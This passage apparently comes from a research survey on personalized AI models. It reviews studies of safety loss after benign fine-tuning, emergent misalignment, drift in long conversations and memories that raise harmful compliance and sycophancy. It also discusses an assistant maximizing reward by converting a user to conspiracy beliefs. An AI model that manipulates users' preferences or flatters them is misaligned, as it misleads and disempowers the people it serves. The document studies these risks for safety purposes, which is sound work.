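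### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A personal model can lose some of its safeguards even if its user never rewards anything harmful. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), several studies have found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Filtering out harmful training data cannot prevent this. *SafeGene* (2026) adds that the problem can return whenever a provider updates a customized model, and proposes a small set of safety weights that can be reused across models.

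Emergent misalignment is a broader change in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The evidence for it is less settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals and notes that the measured amount can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. The models' apparent recovery after a few good examples was largely due to differences in answer length. The best-known cases involve training on faulty code or bad advice, which most users' histories would not resemble.

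The amount of training also affects drift. In *Objective Matters* (2026), a model's apparent personality changed little with small and moderate amounts of fine-tuning and more visibly with larger amounts. The size of the change also depended heavily on the training method. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) disturbs existing behavior less than full fine-tuning. A small LoRA adapter trained once on a short history is therefore less likely to change a model's general character than one that a provider updates for years, but the adapted model's refusals still need checking.

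### Memory and long conversations

An assistant can also drift while its weights stay fixed. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), GPT-5 played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with the open model Qwen 3 32B. The model's internal activity stayed close to its usual assistant pattern in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in coding too, in sessions of thousands of steps. Of the 23 models it tested, some changed almost immediately and one hardly changed at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner, so such drift is much easier to reverse than a change in weights.

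Stored memories can carry an effect from one conversation to the next. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories made assistants more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. The effect was largest in systems that stored detailed episodes and smallest in Mem0, which stores more abstract memories. But Mem0's extracts greatly increased sycophancy in the last section's experiments, so a memory design that limits one risk may increase another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations increased as memory built up in ordinary use.

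Personal information can also make answers safer. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark about students, all the selected models had higher average safety scores when they read a structured profile of the student. A model can protect a vulnerable person better if it knows about the vulnerability. This finding is compatible with the earlier results, which concern refusing harmful requests rather than fitting advice to the person.

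### Whether users change

People's opinions can change after they read a single AI response. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants agreed with the AI's position 50.0% of the time before reading its response, a rate set by the study's design, and 65.2% of the time afterward. This does not show that the change lasted or affected their deeper values.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a controlled comparison of personalized and ordinary assistants, found mostly small differences. In the study, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's assistant remembered earlier sessions, another's read a summary of a survey about the user, and the third group's had no personal information. People in all three groups felt closer to the assistant over time, at about the same rate. Personalization did not make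 people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. People with personalized assistants were slightly less likely than the others to say afterward that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

By the end of the five days, all groups found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from a chatbot. Every participant used an assistant, so the change could have come from answering the same questions twice rather than from using one. The study was also short, and none of the assistants was trained on the participants' ratings.

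Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral assistants in a three-week study of 1,364 people. People with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people. The assistants kept no memory between conversations, so an assistant can affect its users without adapting to them. The result also bears on the loop, because friends who disagree might help slow it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which using ChatGPT for emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to use it that way.

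Evidence that values change is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, but detected no distorted value judgments. They consider these figures lower limits because people may not notice such changes or return to report them.

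In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Over those two years, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Showing people their old statements may have encouraged them to agree, and preferences about AI are only a small part of a person's values. Still, the result is evidence that ordinary use does not quickly change what people want from an assistant.

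### Whether each side reinforces the other

*PRISM-X* also tested whether the model and the user reinforce each other's sycophancy within a conversation. Each tended to be more sycophantic after the other had been, but the effects were small. An extra point of sycophancy from the model predicted 0.057 points more from the user in the next turn, and an extra point from the user predicted 0.151 points more from the model. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.01, so less than 1% of an increase in the model's sycophancy would come back through the user in one exchange. The analysis shows which changes came first, but something else in the conversation could have caused both.

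When GPT-4o played the users, the model became less sycophantic after a more sycophantic turn from the user, the opposite of what happened with people. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) found strong reinforcement across 300 simulated conversations, in which the users showed confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. Paranoid statements by the chatbot predicted more paranoia from the simulated user, and vice versa. Simulations can therefore produce either result, depending on how the simulated users behave, so they are a poor basis for estimating how fast real people would drift.

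None of these studies followed real people while a provider repeatedly retrained a model on each person's ratings. Evidence supports every step of the loop, but the full loop in a personal model remains a plausible prediction.

### When satisfying a want does not serve the person

People's preferences can change because they have learned something, so measuring a change does not show whether it was bad. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an assistant should satisfy when its actions can alter them.

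In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob does not want this now, so the first exposure scores −100 by his present preferences. Once he believes, he wants more, and each further exposure scores +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onward. An assistant that maximizes this total, scoring each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him. His later approval shows that the assistant satisfied the preferences it created, but not that it served him.

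Using Bob's original preferences would solve this case but cause trouble in others. If he had started as a believer, the assistant would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, including these five.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
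| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
| All the person's possible preferences, each of which must favor the AI's actions over inaction | May allow the AI to do nothing |

All eight either permit influence that people have good reason to reject or are too cautious to be practical. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a student who dislikes a subject at first and comes to love it, where most people would welcome the influence. A formula that uses only the scores cannot tell the two cases apart. But teachers and friends routinely influence people without a complete theory of when this is acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make similarly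 acceptable trade-offs.

Asking the user again later is a weak safeguard for a personal model, because someone whose views have shifted may sincerely endorse the model that shifted them. A better check would include what the user said beforehand about the kinds of influence they would accept, while leaving them free to change their mind.

### Limits on personalization

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control, developed from their *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Laws forbid some content, such as incitement to genocide, for everyone. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own rules. Users can adjust whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

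This settles who may decide what, but it handles forbidden content better than gradual change. A model that slowly stops correcting its user breaks no law and may break no company rule. To cover drift, the second level would need rules about conduct, such as a requirement that personalization not make a model less accurate.

Another proposal is to let a model adapt its style and learn facts about the user but keep its values fixed. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests that models can often adapt tone, length and format safely, provided personalization stays subordinate to privacy, autonomy and non-manipulation. But a harmless-looking preference can affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave assistants memories of traits such as thrift or impatience, then set them professional tasks where those traits were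 irrelevant. The assistants chose worse settings for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. All eight models were affected, though ordinary rates are probably lower because the researchers had refined the scenarios to expose the problem.

Facts about the user can also cause value drift. *DRIFTLENS* (Reddy, 2026) found that storing a user's age, occupation or disability changed which values appeared in a model's reasoning on open-ended questions, even when the final answer looked reasonable. Further training only partly reduced the effect. Sorting what goes into a profile therefore helps, but providers also have to check what the model produces. With personal weights, even the sorting is difficult, because providers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the tone or the opinion.

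A third option is to penalize the personal model for moving away from the released one. In the calculation above, this adds −cm to each update, and the drift stops when both the assistant and the user reach aδ/c. With the earlier values, they stop at 5 if c is 0.1 and at 1 if c is 0.5. The provider has to keep measuring against the released model, because a penalty measured only against the previous personal version slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

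The training in *PRISM-X* included a penalty of this kind, but sycophancy still rose. A stronger penalty might have prevented that, but also some useful adaptation. Penalties on average change also allow large changes on a few subjects. A uniform limit hurts outlier users the most because they need the model to change the most. It would be better to allow large changes in style and almost none in accuracy, which requires testing each separately.

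### Testing many personal models

A provider can test one general model thoroughly before releasing it, but spot checks of a million personal models would probably miss rare cases of serious drift. If one model in 10,000 has drifted badly, there are 100 such models, but a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one. If the provider instead checked every model with a test that wrongly flags 1% of sound models, it would get about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the test caught all 100 bad models, about 99 of every 100 flagged models would be sound, so the provider would need a second, more careful test for everything it flagged.

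Each test should compare the personal model with its released version on the same questions, and include the user's profile so that any cues are present. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares models before and after tuning and adds a matched control tuned on harmless data. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) uses an adapter trained on a different user's history as a control. On film tagging, training on the user's own history raised accuracy by 12.7 points, while training on another user's history raised it by 1.2. In a safety test, the same comparison would help show whether a change came from the user's data or from the extra training.

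Shared components could reduce the testing needed. Sui and colleagues' system combines adapters from a common bank of 32, which a provider could test once for everyone. The provider would still have to test combinations, since adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together. If training happens on the user's phone and the weights never leave it, the tests have to run there too.

Some checks can run while people use the assistant. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes one that examines retrieved memories before the model answers. The check caught 97% and 98% of risky cases in two tests, but those figures don't measure false alarms. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends making personalization opt-in, letting users inspect and delete what shapes it, and keeping a non-personalized version available. Users can then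 ask both versions the same question, which is an easy way to notice drift.

### Whose standards the model keeps

All these safeguards treat the released model as the right reference, an assumption that outlier users have reason to question. Developers commonly fit that model to the choices of a limited group. Kirk and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on bounds, call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and say that the feedback typically came from fewer than 100 people. Users whose religion, politics or way of life was rare in that group may feel that the majority is correcting them when their model is returned to the released standards.

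Sharma and colleagues make the related argument that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgments may disempower them, even with good intentions. A general model can also influence everyone in the same direction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how feedback between people and language models could entrench false beliefs and reduce the diversity of views. It reports some loss of diversity around the release of new model versions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and presents this as partial support for the hypothesis.

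This objection is strong against fixed standards about how people should live. It is much weaker against standards of accuracy, because a rare belief about a medicine can be as wrong as a common one. It also does not justify training on approval, which can replace the majority's values with whatever the user enjoyed hearing. In the hardest cases, people disagree about whether the facts are settled, so a provider's decision to correct the user is itself open to challenge.

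Letting users state their preferences avoids part of the problem, because a stated preference changes only when the user edits it and so cannot drift through a series of small updates. *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit choices at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from their behavior or background. But the assistant that read a written description was the least popular of the four, largely because it gave shorter answers. The researchers used small models and simple prompts, and expect written preferences to work better with stronger ones.

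### Why speech recognition is different

A personal speech recognizer hardly has this problem, because its user corrects it with the words they said. A more flattering or emphatic transcript would be wrong, so δ is close to zero. The transcript also has little influence on what the speaker meant to say, so b is close to zero too.

Such a recognizer may still lose accuracy on other voices or learn a mistake that the user overlooked while correcting transcripts. Testing it on new recordings with carefully checked transcripts reveals both problems, and the provider can then restore the earlier weights. The risk would be greater if the recognizer also rewrote what people said. A person with dysarthria might come to approve of messages that sound more fluent but no longer quite match what they meant.
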